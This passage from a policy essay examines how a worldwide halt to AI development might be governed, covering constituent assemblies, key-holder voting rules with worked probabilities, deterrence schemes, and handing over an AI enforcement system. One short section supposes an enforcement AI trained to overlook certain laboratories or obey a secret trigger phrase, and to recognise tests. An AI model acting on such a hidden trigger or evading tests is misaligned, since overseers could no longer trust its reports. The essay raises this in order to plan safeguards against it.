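| Chile, 2021–22 | 155 elected members | 12 months | 62% of voters rejected it on 4 September 2022 |
| Chile, 2023 | 24 appointed experts, then 51 elected members | 8 months | 56% of voters rejected it on 17 December 2023 |

Congress had asked the Philadelphia delegates only to revise the Articles of Confederation, but they wrote a new constitution that needed ratification by nine states rather than all thirteen. They also asked special conventions to ratify it, so state legislators, who stood to lose power, didn't get the final say. After the ninth approval, the remaining states had to join the union or be left out. Virginia ratified by 89 votes to 79 and New York by 30 to 27. Rhode Island held out until 1790, then joined by 34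 to 32 after the US Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

If each of the thirteen states had an independent 80% chance of ratifying, all thirteen would ratify only 5.5% of the time, but at least nine, the number required, would ratify 90% of the time. The European constitution needed all 25 member states. Even if each had an independent 95% chance of approving it, all 25 would do so only 28% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, because real decisions influence one another.

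The European Convention consisted of representatives of governments, national parliaments and EU institutions, and was chaired by former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. It worked by consensus and never voted on the whole text. Governments amended the draft and signed it in October 2004. After French and Dutch voters rejected it, governments put most of its contents into the Treaty of Lisbon. Every member state except Ireland ratified that treaty by parliamentary vote alone. Irish voters rejected it in a 2008 referendum and accepted it in 2009 after Ireland received guarantees. Most of the Convention's work survived, but many voters thought their governments had ignored them.

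Europe's governments kept the powers most relevant to a halt. *The Politics of World Federation* points out that they pooled coal, steel, trade and a currency but kept control of defence and foreign policy.

Iceland began work on a new constitution after its banks collapsed in 2008. A forum of 950 people, most selected at random, discussed the country's values, and voters then chose 25 drafters from 522 candidates. When the Supreme Court annulled that election over flaws in the voting procedure, parliament appointed almost the same people to a council. They published drafts online, took comments from the public and approved the result unanimously. The drafters had public support but couldn't make parliament act, and the existing constitution required two successive parliaments to pass any change. The first let the bill lapse before the 2013 election, and the parties that won the election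 didn't want it.

Chile's first convention followed mass protests and a 2020 referendum in which 78% voted for a new constitution. Each article needed a two-thirds majority, but this did not force compromise because the right won only 37 of the 155 seats, short of the 52 it needed to block anything. The left and its allies could write the text without it. About 43% of voters had taken part in electing the convention. Voting was compulsory in the final referendum, where turnout was 86% and voters rejected the draft. In 2023 the right won enough seats to write a second draft without the left, and voters rejected that one too. Both drafts came from majorities that did not need their opponents' votes, though an unpopular government and economic troubles probably also contributed to the rejections.

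These cases make ratification look harder than it usually is. Zachary Elkins and Alexander Hudson studied 179 referendums on new constitutions between 1789 and 2016 and found that voters approved about 94% of them. But many of those votes took place under authoritarian governments, and a worldwide vote would include both free and unfree countries.

### How the drafters' interests shape the result

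The political theorist Jon Elster argued in 1995 that reason, passion and interest all influence people who write constitutions. He was especially concerned with interest. Drafters may protect their own property or careers, or favour their party, region or institution. A parliament that writes a constitution tends to give parliament a large role, which is why Elster preferred a separate assembly that dissolves when its work is done.

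The Polish Communists who negotiated a new system in 1989 are one of his examples of group interest. They wanted a strong presidency because they expected their leader, Wojciech Jaruzelski, to hold it. He became president that July, but by the end of 1990 voters had elected the opposition leader, Lech Wałęsa, to the office. Drafters who can't foresee who will benefit from a rule have more reason to make it fair. A halt might last for decades, which makes the beneficiaries harder to foresee, but everybody already knows which countries have the most chips.

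Elster also distinguishes upstream constraints, such as an assembly's mandate and membership, which its conveners set, from downstream constraints, which come from the people who must ratify its work. Upstream constraints often fail. The Philadelphia delegates ignored their instructions, and in 1789 members of the French Estates-General, which the king had summoned mainly to deal with his debts, declared themselves a national assembly and began to write a constitution. Likewise, an assembly that a holder convened to write rules for inspections might claim authority over the whole world economy. Downstream constraints usually have more force, although Chile's drafters twice misjudged what voters would ratify.

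Public debate can moderate delegates' demands, because they can't openly say that a rule suits them and have to look for principles that others might accept. But it also makes it harder for them to change their minds. The Philadelphia convention met in secret and could reopen questions it had already settled. The French assembly met before noisy public galleries, and its members feared for their safety if they voted the wrong way. Elster therefore favours public consultation at the start and ratification at the end, with some private bargaining in between. The private stage suits a halt, because delegates would have to discuss the weaknesses of inspections without revealing them to potential violators.

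### Choosing members, seats and voting rules

Elections give delegates the clearest mandate, but they favour organised parties and rich candidates, and in many countries the government would decide who won. Governments could appoint delegates quickly and would be more likely to respect the assembly's decisions, but an appointed assembly would resemble an ordinary treaty conference, and dictators would appoint delegates who represented only them.

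Random selection makes it much harder to buy a seat or campaign for one. Fortune (2023) published a proposal for a randomly selected global assembly on AI, which would agree on the limits of the technology and leave detailed policy to local assemblies. The proposal cites the Conference on the Future of Europe, which used four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens in 2021 and 2022. However, random selection can leave small countries without a member. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn evenly from the whole world would include about 177 Indians and 42 Americans, but a country of one million people would have only an 11% chance of having a member. Governments could also put pressure on the families of citizens who took part. Many people would decline to take part, so the organisers would have to correct for who accepted.

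The choice of how to share out seats or votes matters even more to governments. Approximate current figures for population and GDP give these shares:

| Rule | India | China | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| By population | 18% | 17% | 4% | Almost none |
| By GDP | 4% | 17% | 26% | Almost none |
| Half population, half GDP | 11% | 17% | 15% | Almost none |

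With one vote per state, the 97 smallest UN members would have a majority while representing less than 4% of the world's people. If seats were proportional to population, India and China together could block anything that needed two-thirds. An assembly that met repeatedly would also need to fix population figures in advance, in case a country later used technology to grow its population very fast or asked to count digital minds as citizens.

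The Philadelphia convention combined the rules by basing seats in one house on population and giving each state an equal number in the other. A global assembly could do the same by requiring each clause to win a majority of delegates and a majority of states. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, lists the main options as weighted or unweighted votes combined with a simple majority, a larger one or unanimity. Larger majorities protect the losing side but make it easier to block any proposal. For a halt, the assembly could reasonably require two-thirds for the rules on ending or relaxing it and a simple majority for matters such as office procedures.

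Ratification needs a threshold low enough that one small country can't block it, but the United States and China both have to ratify. If each had an independent 80% chance of ratifying, the chance that both would ratify would be 64%. To get both, the assembly would probably have to give them something close to a veto over the draft, which an assembly of peoples is supposed to avoid.

### Guerreschi's assembly for AI

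Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, has worked out the most detailed plan for a constituent assembly on AI. His *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (2023) called for a group of diverse countries to agree on election rules by the end of 2024 and hold a two-month assembly in Geneva in 2025. He took the idea partly from Sam Altman, who had suggested the U.S. Constitutional Convention of 1787 as a model for governing AI.

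The process would start small, like the one that led to the US Constitution. Delegates from only five states attended the Annapolis Convention of 1786, which called for the Philadelphia convention. Guerreschi has given different figures for the starting group. *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?* suggests it might be about 30 nations with 20% of the world's population. In *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* (2024), the first seven states and AI laboratories would agree on the initial rules and receive temporary economic and political advantages.

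His Harnessing AI Risk Initiative gives more of the design:

- Citizens would directly elect 20% of the delegates, and random selection would supply another 5%. Governments would presumably appoint the rest.
- Votes would depend mainly on population and GDP. The weight of GDP would fall to zero as literacy and internet access spread.
- The United States and China could join at any time, but neither could take part until the other had joined as well.
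- The assembly would draft a treaty for a safety agency that enforces a worldwide ban on dangerous AI, a public AI laboratory costing at least $15 billion, and an agency to certify secure computer systems.

The rule on joining is clever because neither power would have to fear that the other had shaped the assembly in its absence. But both would then join under rules that smaller states had already written. The falling weight of GDP would be harder to get accepted. If population and GDP began with equal weight, the American share of the votes would drop from about 15% to 4%, while China's would hardly change. The mandate would also have to be narrowed for a halt, since Guerreschi wants the laboratory to lead the world in AI or come close to it.

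*Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention lead to the governance we need for AI?* acknowledges that a good founding document can still go wrong, as in the United States, where a few people have gained enormous influence over politics through money and media. Its remedies include periodic revision of the constitution. Scheduled revision would be risky for a halt, because every conference would be a chance to weaken the limits. It would be safer to let a conference change who runs the halt but require a much larger majority to relax the limits.

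No assembly met in 2025, and Guerreschi's plans have shifted steadily towards the great powers. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) adapted the 1787 model to give the United States, China and other powerful states more say. In a later funding appeal, Guerreschi wrote that the outcome "is all in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. In late 2026 his Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI was trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to support a treaty. It was spending about $7,500 a month and seeking $30,000 to cover the next 90 days. A project this small can't show that an assembly is impossible, but the change of strategy suggests that one of the idea's strongest supporters has become less confident in it.

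### MacAskill's convention

William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), a work-in-progress note from Forethought, proposes something faster and much less democratic:

1. Experts define in advance a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Technical benchmarks, investment and economic indicators guide them, but a panel makes the final decision.
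2. The United States promises beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month when the panel declares that AI has crossed the threshold.
3. During that month, it hosts a convention. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and don't steal model weights or take other aggressive action.
4. The delegates draft treaties on the issues that an intelligence explosion would raise, including limits on AI, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and the survival of democracy once machines can replace soldiers.

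MacAskill expects the United States to remain in charge, for reasons of political feasibility, so his convention is closer to a peace conference than to a constituent assembly. Its main strength is that a declared threshold would trigger it. This would give politicians an obvious day on which to act, which gradual progress never does, and campaigners and researchers could prepare for it. Delegates would also have better AI to help them think than exists today.

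The month MacAskill proposes is very short. The delegates in Philadelphia needed nearly four months to write rules for thirteen states that shared a language and had recently fought a war together. MacAskill replies that people often do most of the drafting before a convention meets, and that this one could be extended. He thinks a country with a lead of well over a month could pause and stay ahead. That assumption looks weaker now that the leading American companies are only a few months apart, although a national pause would bind them all equally because they are in the same country. Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay is longer than MacAskill's month, but it covers only the initial training of one company's next model.

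He considers the objection that the United States would soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. He answers that it might keep its promises anyway, or that the treaties could require further development to go through an international project. The objection is also why he wants the threshold early, while other countries can still threaten to withhold equipment or steal weights. An AI-enforced halt weakens his case if it comes first, because the holder is then already safe from most threats when the convention opens. A convention meant to bind the holder should therefore finish its main work before the halt begins.

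A commenter on the note raised a different problem. The panel might declare the threshold too early, or the explosion might never come and everyone would be left waiting while other dangers grew. A halt is a clearer trigger because people will know when it has started. A holder could publish the membership rules beforehand and promise to convene delegates within, for example, 90 days of the halt. The delegates also wouldn't need to finish in a month, because nobody could legally race to develop AI while they talked.

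### Why an assembly needs a caretaker

Delegates can write enforcement rules, such as a requirement that inspectors reach a suspect data centre within 24 hours, but they can't carry them out. They would not have the staff, training or access to intelligence to run an enforcement system, and a few hundred people debating in public couldn't respond to a breakout that takes days. A caretaker has to run the halt while they work, which might be the original holder, a group of states or a technical agency.

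This could take several years. Suppose the organisers need one year to choose delegates, one to draft and two to ratify. If the yearly risk of collapse is 3% under the holder and 1% under a lasting recipient, the illustrative rates used earlier, four years of waiting would add about 7.5 percentage points to the chance that the halt fails. The caretaker would also have four years to make itself hard to replace.

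Russia is the clearest example of a caretaker government refusing to hand power to a constituent assembly. When the Bolsheviks took power in November 1917, they called their government provisional and said it would rule until a constituent assembly met. They won only about a quarter of the vote. The assembly met for one night in January 1918, and then the government's guards closed it. In France, voters approved a democratic constitution in 1793, but the National Convention, which had drafted it, suspended it that October until peace came, and it never took effect. Both governments cited an emergency, and a caretaker enforcing a halt to AI development could cite one every year to delay giving up power.

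A caretaker could also capture an assembly without force, for example by offering delegates jobs. It would know far more than the delegates about chips, hidden projects and the enforcement system, and it could exaggerate any danger that made its staff look essential. If the delegates relied on its AI to summarise evidence or draft clauses, as MacAskill's plan for AI assistance might encourage, the caretaker could influence the text in ways few of them would notice.

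The most subtle danger is that the caretaker may benefit if the draft fails. When Chile's voters rejected the new drafts, they kept their old constitution. If the world's voters rejected a constitution for the halt, they would presumably keep the caretaker. A caretaker that wanted to stay could therefore help to bring about a bad draft. The organisers could remove this incentive by naming a fallback before the assembly opens, such as a council of states that takes over if ratification fails by a set date.

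South Africa shows that an old regime can limit an assembly without controlling it. In 1993, negotiators from the white minority government, the African National Congress and other parties agreed on 34 principles that any final constitution had to respect. The parliament elected in 1994 then served as the constituent assembly, and a new Constitutional Court checked its text against the principles. The court rejected the first version in September 1996 and approved a revised one that December. A holder could use the same method to protect a few essentials, such as the ban on dangerous training. South Africa's transfer of power worked partly because the old government needed a settlement. A holder with an enforcement system might not need one, and no court could make it accept an unwelcome ruling.

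The assembly would be more independent if it met outside the caretaker's territory and had its own budget, its own engineers and AI tools from more than one supplier. Its members could also agree to wait some years before taking any post they create. France's National Constituent Assembly adopted a similar rule in 1791, barring its members from the next legislature, which therefore lacked their experience. The global assembly should never control the enforcement system, because delegates who could use it might decide not to disband.

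### Judging an assembly by the four tests

Legitimacy is the reason to want an assembly, because no other candidate would ask the people who will live under the halt what its rules should be. An assembly with representative members, publicly stated reasons and a real ratification vote could far exceed the minimum in Buchanan and Keohane's standard. An unrepresentative one, such as those at Geneva and Interlaken, would fall short of that minimum. MacAskill's convention would be in between, with governments taking part on terms that one of them had set.

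An assembly would not be competent to run the halt, but it could draft a constitution well if it had independent advisers and a narrow mandate. A wider mandate gives people more reasons to vote against the result. Chile's 2022 draft constitution, which voters rejected, had 388 articles. Some proposals for AI go well beyond safety. *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, proposes covering topics from emergency powers to research on machine consciousness. A constitution for a halt could leave out nearly all of these.

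Resistance to capture depends mostly on the caretaker. A temporary assembly has less time to accumulate power, and random selection makes its members harder to bribe, but no rule the assembly writes can force out a caretaker who controls an enforcement system and faces no outside check.

The assembly is supposed to disband, so the persistence test applies to the constitution it leaves behind. Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that half of all national constitutions last no more than nineteen years, equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 3.6%. Replacing a constitution needn't end a halt, but it would reopen every question about who controls the halt. An assembly therefore makes sense for writing or reviewing another recipient's charter, provided that recipient can start work before the delegates finish.

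## One recipient or several

Whoever writes the charter for a halt, whether governments or an assembly, must decide whether to give all seven powers to one institution. They can divide the powers by giving different jobs to different bodies, so that one sets training limits and another inspects data centres. They can also use joint control, where several bodies share a power and can use it only when enough of them agree. The United States does both. It separates powers by having Congress pass laws and the president carry them out, and it uses joint control for treaties, which need the consent of both the president and two-thirds of the senators present.

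### Giving different powers to different bodies

One plausible split would look like this:

| Power | Who would use it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and tracking chips | Inspection agency | National customs and intelligence services |
| Inspecting how chips are used | Inspection agency | A second technical team |
| Setting and changing limits | Council of states | An assembly of all members, for any loosening |
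| Licensing permitted work | National regulators | Inspection agency |
| Punishing violators | Member states, with the council's approval | Court |
| Holding the enforcement system | A technical operator that only follows orders | Several key-holders, who approve the orders |
| Deciding when the halt ends | Council and assembly together | Court, on procedure only |

Dividing power among inspectors, a council and a court limits what any one of them can do if it is captured. Inspectors who can't punish anyone have less to gain from a false accusation, and a council that wants to punish a rival needs evidence from inspectors it doesn't control. The court would have to rule within days, and often after the event, because a prohibited training run could finish before an ordinary hearing began.

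Belfield proposes a simpler version in which national regulators would license AI projects, an international agency would certify the regulators, and only countries with certified regulators could import advanced chips. This gives the agency a way to enforce its decisions without weapons, but it does little about chips that a country already has or makes itself.

Separating the powers also creates new ways to fail. Suppose the inspectors, the council and the states that use force each independently do their job properly 95% of the time. All three would succeed only 86% of the time (0.95³), and a violation could get through whenever one of them failed. A problem can also be missed because no body is responsible for it, as Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites were before 1991. Backup requires giving two bodies the same job, for example by adding a second inspection team.

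### The debate over centralising AI governance

Researchers were debating whether one body or several should govern AI before anyone had published a detailed plan for a halt. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade and environmental treaties. A single institution can be very influential. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. Separate institutions can work against each other. From 1987, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged companies to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and states took nearly thirty years to correct this.

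The best argument for one recipient in a halt is speed. If inspectors find a suspicious cluster, a single director can order the chips shut off that afternoon, and is clearly responsible if that doesn't happen. Four bodies might take days to agree on which of them should decide.

However, Cihon and colleagues warn that a central institution can be slow to set up and brittle afterwards. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. This is better evidence against having many negotiators than against having one institution, since a small group could found a central body quickly. Brittleness is the more serious objection for a halt. If one body holds every power, its capture or collapse affects them all, and states may be stuck with a bad design, which Cihon and colleagues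 call "a fate worse than fragmentation".

Capture is a risk with either one recipient or several. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, but having many separate bodies favors powerful states, which can afford to send people to more of them than small states can. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of the design matter more than the number of institutions. They were writing about AI policy in general, before governments took the risk of superintelligence seriously.

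Defenders of fragmentation have since become more confident. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, compare good AI governance to the internet, which has many routes and keeps working when one of them fails. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) supports a similar view with Elinor Ostrom's research on water and fisheries, which found that overlapping public and private bodies can manage a shared resource. Both arguments suit technical standards and ordinary regulation, where countries can try different rules and learn from the failures that Kerry and colleagues expect. During a halt, a failed experiment in how to inspect a data centre is tolerable, but a failure to stop a country's dangerous training is not.

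Today's fragmented AI governance does not provide checks either. In July 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, open to every state and devoted mainly to spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compare it with fourteen other arrangements. They see a second centre of AI governance forming beside the Western-led bodies, which tend to choose members by shared values and concentrate on rights and safety. In June 2026 the Chinese organisation was still a proposal and lacked most of what a working institution needs. If a holder split enforcement of a halt between the two camps, each would police itself, much as national governments would, so the split would produce neither separated powers nor joint control.

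Power can also be divided in name only. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that nobody can design institutions for AI without considering who holds power, and points out that a handful of companies make many of the most important decisions. Four bodies that rented their AI from the same company, or got most of their money from the same government, would in effect be a single recipient.

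### How many keys to require

Joint control usually takes the form of k-of-n control, in which at least *k* of *n* key-holders must agree before anything happens. Two mistakes are possible. The key-holders may take an action that they shouldn't, or fail to take one that they should. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed this trade-off for committees that approve projects. If each member approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* approve is the sum, for every *j* from *k* to *n*, of

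C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*.

Suppose each key-holder has a 10% chance of agreeing to a wrongful action and a 20% chance of refusing a necessary one. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a wrongful action goes ahead if exactly two holders err, which has a chance of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, or if all three do, which adds 0.1%. The same method gives the other rows:

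| Keys needed | Chance of a wrongful action | Chance of failing to act when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 10% | 20% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

A 3-of-5 rule allows fewer wrongful actions than a single holder and blocks fewer necessary ones. Requiring unanimity almost rules out wrongful action, but it blocks two out of three necessary actions.

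The best rule depends on how much damage each mistake does and how often each situation arises. Let *R* be the frequency of wrongful proposals times the harm of accepting one, divided by the frequency of necessary proposals times the harm of refusing one. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, with five holders and the error rates above, requiring *k* + 1 keys is better than requiring *k* whenever *R* is greater than (0.8/0.1)^*k* × (0.2/0.9)^(5 − *k*). Two keys are therefore best when *R* is between about 0.02 and 0.7, three when it is between 0.7 and 25, and four when it is between 25 and 910.

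Different acts therefore need different numbers of keys. If nine out of ten alarms about secret training are false, but ignoring a real one is 100 times worse than wrongly shutting down a data centre for a while, then *R* is 0.09 and two keys out of five should be enough to shut a site down. If half of all proposals to loosen the limits are premature, and loosening too early is 100 times worse than waiting too long, then *R* is 100 and loosening should take four keys. These ratios are guesses, but they may be good enough, because the recommended number of keys changes only when *R* changes a great deal.

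### When key-holders make the same mistakes

The table's figures hold only if the key-holders err independently. If they share an ally, an interest or an adviser, they will often be wrong together. Suppose all five holders follow the same adviser one time in five and otherwise decide independently, and the adviser has the same error rates as they do. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the chance of a wrongful action is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.86%, or about 2.7%, which is about three times the earlier figure. Under unanimity, it rises 2,000-fold, from 0.001% to 2%.

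Governments that depend on AI to interpret evidence could easily end up in this position. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven companies answer questions about how sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*, then *n* judges are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

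*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of about 0.2 among ten AI judges, which made them as informative as 3.5 independent judges. Choosing different suppliers only partly reduces shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more of the same mistakes, but so do more accurate models in general. These experiments tested AI models on short questions, not governments in a crisis, so the exact numbers won't apply here.

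Shared interests are harder to measure and may matter more. Every government with a large AI industry has a reason to loosen the limits, and a government that relies on another for its defence will find it hard to refuse its requests. Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members want the same thing and differ only in judgement. Key-holders may instead refuse to act because they want to protect a friend or win a concession on an unrelated issue. They may also check less carefully because they expect the others to catch mistakes. It therefore makes sense to choose key-holders whose interests conflict, even though they will agree less often.

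### What happens when nobody agrees

The number of keys matters less than what happens if the holders can't agree. Suppose five holders with the error rates above vote on the halt once a year, and ending it in the first twenty years would always be a mistake. If the halt continues unless three of them vote to lift it, it has an 84% chance of lasting twenty years. If it lapses unless three of the same five holders vote to renew it, the chance is 30%.

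The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024, 13 of the 15 members voted to renew the mandate, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April (Security Council Report, *May 2024 Monthly Forecast*, 2024), while the sanctions remained in force (Associated Press, 2024). A halt could fail in the same way if its limits stayed in force but nobody was left to check them. The inspectors and their budget therefore have to continue by default, along with the rules.

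Under the Iran deal, deadlock brought the restrictions back instead. Mishra (2025) reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that the 2025 resolution to keep sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed. But an automatic penalty can't make its target cooperate. Iran responded by moving to suspend its inspection arrangement with the IAEA, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025).

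In December 2025 the European Union deliberately changed the default for about €210 billion of frozen Russian central bank assets. Since 2022 all 27 members had needed to agree every six months to keep the assets frozen, so Hungary or Slovakia alone could have released them. Under the new rule, the freeze lasts until at least 15 countries, representing a large majority of the EU's population, vote to lift it (Kyiv Independent, *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets, moving closer to financial lifeline for Ukraine*, 2025). The Swedish research institute SIEPS warns that the legal basis the EU used provides little democratic control, and that countries that opposed the change may block other decisions in return.

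A halt's limits should therefore stay in force during a deadlock, while its punishments lapse. An order that shuts down a country's data centres could expire after 60 days unless the key-holders renew it, provided the country lets inspectors monitor the chips when they are switched back on. But if the limits continue by default, a minority of key-holders can prolong a halt that is no longer needed. The charter could reduce this risk by requiring fewer keys to end the halt after several decades, or once independent scientists agree that the conditions for ending it are met.

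### Letting many states stop dangerous work

A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence gives an international body and individual states separate powers to stop dangerous AI. It builds on the idea that a country will sabotage a rival's AI project if the project threatens to let the rival dominate it. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most advanced chips in a few secure sites and supervise the work there. It could punish violators by cutting off their access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. Each step would need more votes than the last.

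States would have their own means of stopping the work, in case the organisation was captured or a government seized the chips on its territory. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off computing clusters remotely. As a last resort, a single state could attack a data centre with missiles, so the sites would be far from cities. A large enough minority could also force a pause in AI development even if the organisation opposed the pause. The proposal would let the organisation continue developing AI in the meantime, so using it for a halt would mean removing that part.

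The organisation's structure comes from the European Coal and Steel Community. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. Six countries signed a treaty eleven months later, and the institutions began work in the summer of 1952. The High Authority could make binding decisions, but it needed the consent of a Council of Ministers for some of the most important, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. In 1959, as unsold coal piled up, the High Authority asked the Council for emergency powers to limit production, and the Council refused. The Community is good evidence that recent enemies can set up a powerful joint authority in about two years. It is weaker evidence about a halt, because the High Authority never controlled anything like a weapon, and all its members were on the same side in the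 Cold War.

Giving many recipients independent power to stop a project makes it unlikely that all of them will overlook a dangerous one, but it also makes abuse more likely. If ten states could each act alone, and each had a 1% chance a year of attacking a site without good reason, the chance of such an attack would be nearly 10% a year. Requiring 30% of members to agree is much safer if they judge independently. In a body of 30 states with the error rates used above, nine would wrongly agree only about 0.2% of the time. But states vote in blocs. In a body of 100, the European Union's 27 members would need only three more to shut down anyone's computers, and they could use that threat in a trade dispute without carrying it out.

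The proposal relies on gradual escalation to keep missile strikes rare, and its author is unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm. A wrongful stop may be acceptable when it only delays a training run, but it would do much more harm if it also switched off AI that hospitals or power grids depended on. Powers to stop AI development should therefore cover only clusters able to train dangerous models, and states that misuse these powers should pay compensation.

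The enforcement system would also run on computers, but it needs different treatment. If any state could easily destroy those computers, a government that wanted to break out of the halt could destroy them first. A better rule might let a few key-holders suspend the system's power to disable computers but leave its monitoring on. A serious malfunction could still require a complete shutdown, so human inspectors would have to be ready to take over.

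## Transferring, sharing or dismantling the enforcement system

A holder can quickly sign over its legal authority, but the enforcement system is much harder to transfer. It includes software that anyone with access can copy, computers located on some country's territory, and an AI whose behaviour depends on how the holder trained it. The holder has five options.

| Option | What the recipient could do | What the old holder could still do | What happens to the halt |
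|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the whole system | Find and disable any violator | Use a secret copy or a hidden way in | Continues without a gap, but depends on the recipient |
| Split control | Act when enough key-holders agree | Act alone only if it kept a copy or hosts the computers | Continues, but enforcement can stall |
| Reduce it to monitoring | Find violators and report them | Use a copy of the original to disable computers again | Depends on governments to punish violators |
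| Leave it running as a limited guardian | Renew, suspend or replace it, if the controls work | Benefit from any loyalty it trained into the AI | Continues without daily human decisions |
| Destroy it | Use ordinary inspections and sanctions | Become the only party with such a system, if it kept a copy | Weakens, and may collapse into a race |

The options can overlap. For example, several key-holders could share control of a system that only monitors. Nobody has had to make this choice about an AI. The closest precedents are from the 1990s, when Ukraine sent its nuclear weapons to Russia and South Africa destroyed its own.

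### Handing over the whole system

A complete handover of the enforcement system disrupts the halt least, because the same system continues under a new owner. But the old holder is then subject to the power it gave away, with only promises to protect it. Ukraine accepted a similar bargain in 1994, when it agreed to transfer the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for security assurances.

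When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, including about 2,000 long-range warheads. Moscow kept operational control of them, according to the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*. The Kyiv Independent explains that Ukraine could store the weapons but not use them because Russia had the launch codes. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the codes and taken full control within 12 to 18 months.

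Ukraine asked for legally binding security guarantees, but the United States was unwilling to give them. On 5 December 1994 Ukraine signed a memorandum in Budapest with Russia, Britain and the United States. The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) commits the other three to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack or economically coerce it. It also commits them to ask the Security Council for help if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if a question arose about their commitments. It sets no penalty for breaking these commitments. Ukraine also received reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in the warheads, and the last warheads had left for Russia by 1996.

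After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and Britain called the promised consultation in Paris on 5 March. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was in the city but didn't attend, as Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Ukraine's disarmament, recounts in Giacomo's interview *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022). Russia then vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea, and in February 2022 it began its full-scale invasion. Pifer and Budjeryn (2025) point out in their book forum that the difference between "assurances" and real guarantees still matters to any lasting peace.

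Many Ukrainians now regret the deal. But the former American ambassador Steven Pifer told Averre, in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*, that the infrastructure for maintaining the weapons was mostly in Russia and would have been expensive to replace. The Belfer Center conference report adds that Russia might have used force to stop Ukraine taking control. The case is therefore strong evidence that promises without penalties give little protection, but much weaker evidence that Ukraine would have been safer with the weapons. A state that gives up an enforcement system should ask for protection that doesn't depend on the recipient's goodwill, such as a share of the keys.

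### Whether the recipient can trust a system it did not train

The missiles Ukraine inherited also suited the needs of the Soviet Union, which had built them. Budjeryn told Giacomo that their ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more meant they were of little use against neighbouring Russia. An enforcement system might suit its maker in less visible ways. For example, the previous holder could have trained it to overlook certain laboratories or to obey a secret phrase.

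The recipient can address part of the problem with ordinary security measures, such as replacing the access keys, computers and network equipment and removing staff it distrusts. It can't secure the AI's training this way, because nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from its weights. Inspectors could plant violations at the old holder's sites and see whether the system reports them. But a capable AI might recognise the tests, and no number of successful tests would rule out a secret trigger phrase that the testers never tried.

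Training a replacement enforcement system from scratch would avoid anything the old holder had hidden in the original. However, it would require the kind of training run that the halt forbids, and it would leave the world with two dangerous systems. It would be better to build trust during the original training, when engineers from rival states could watch the data going in. A recipient that arrives afterwards has to rely on records that the holder could have edited.

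Will MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought on an international AGI project would have members set limits on the AI's basic principles by a two-thirds vote, such as a rule that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. The rule is sensible, but only people who could check the training would know whether the AI followed it. Even an honest holder may have introduced a fault during training without noticing, so a recipient should treat the system's reports as tips for human inspectors, at least until the system has years of confirmed results.

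### Splitting control of the weights

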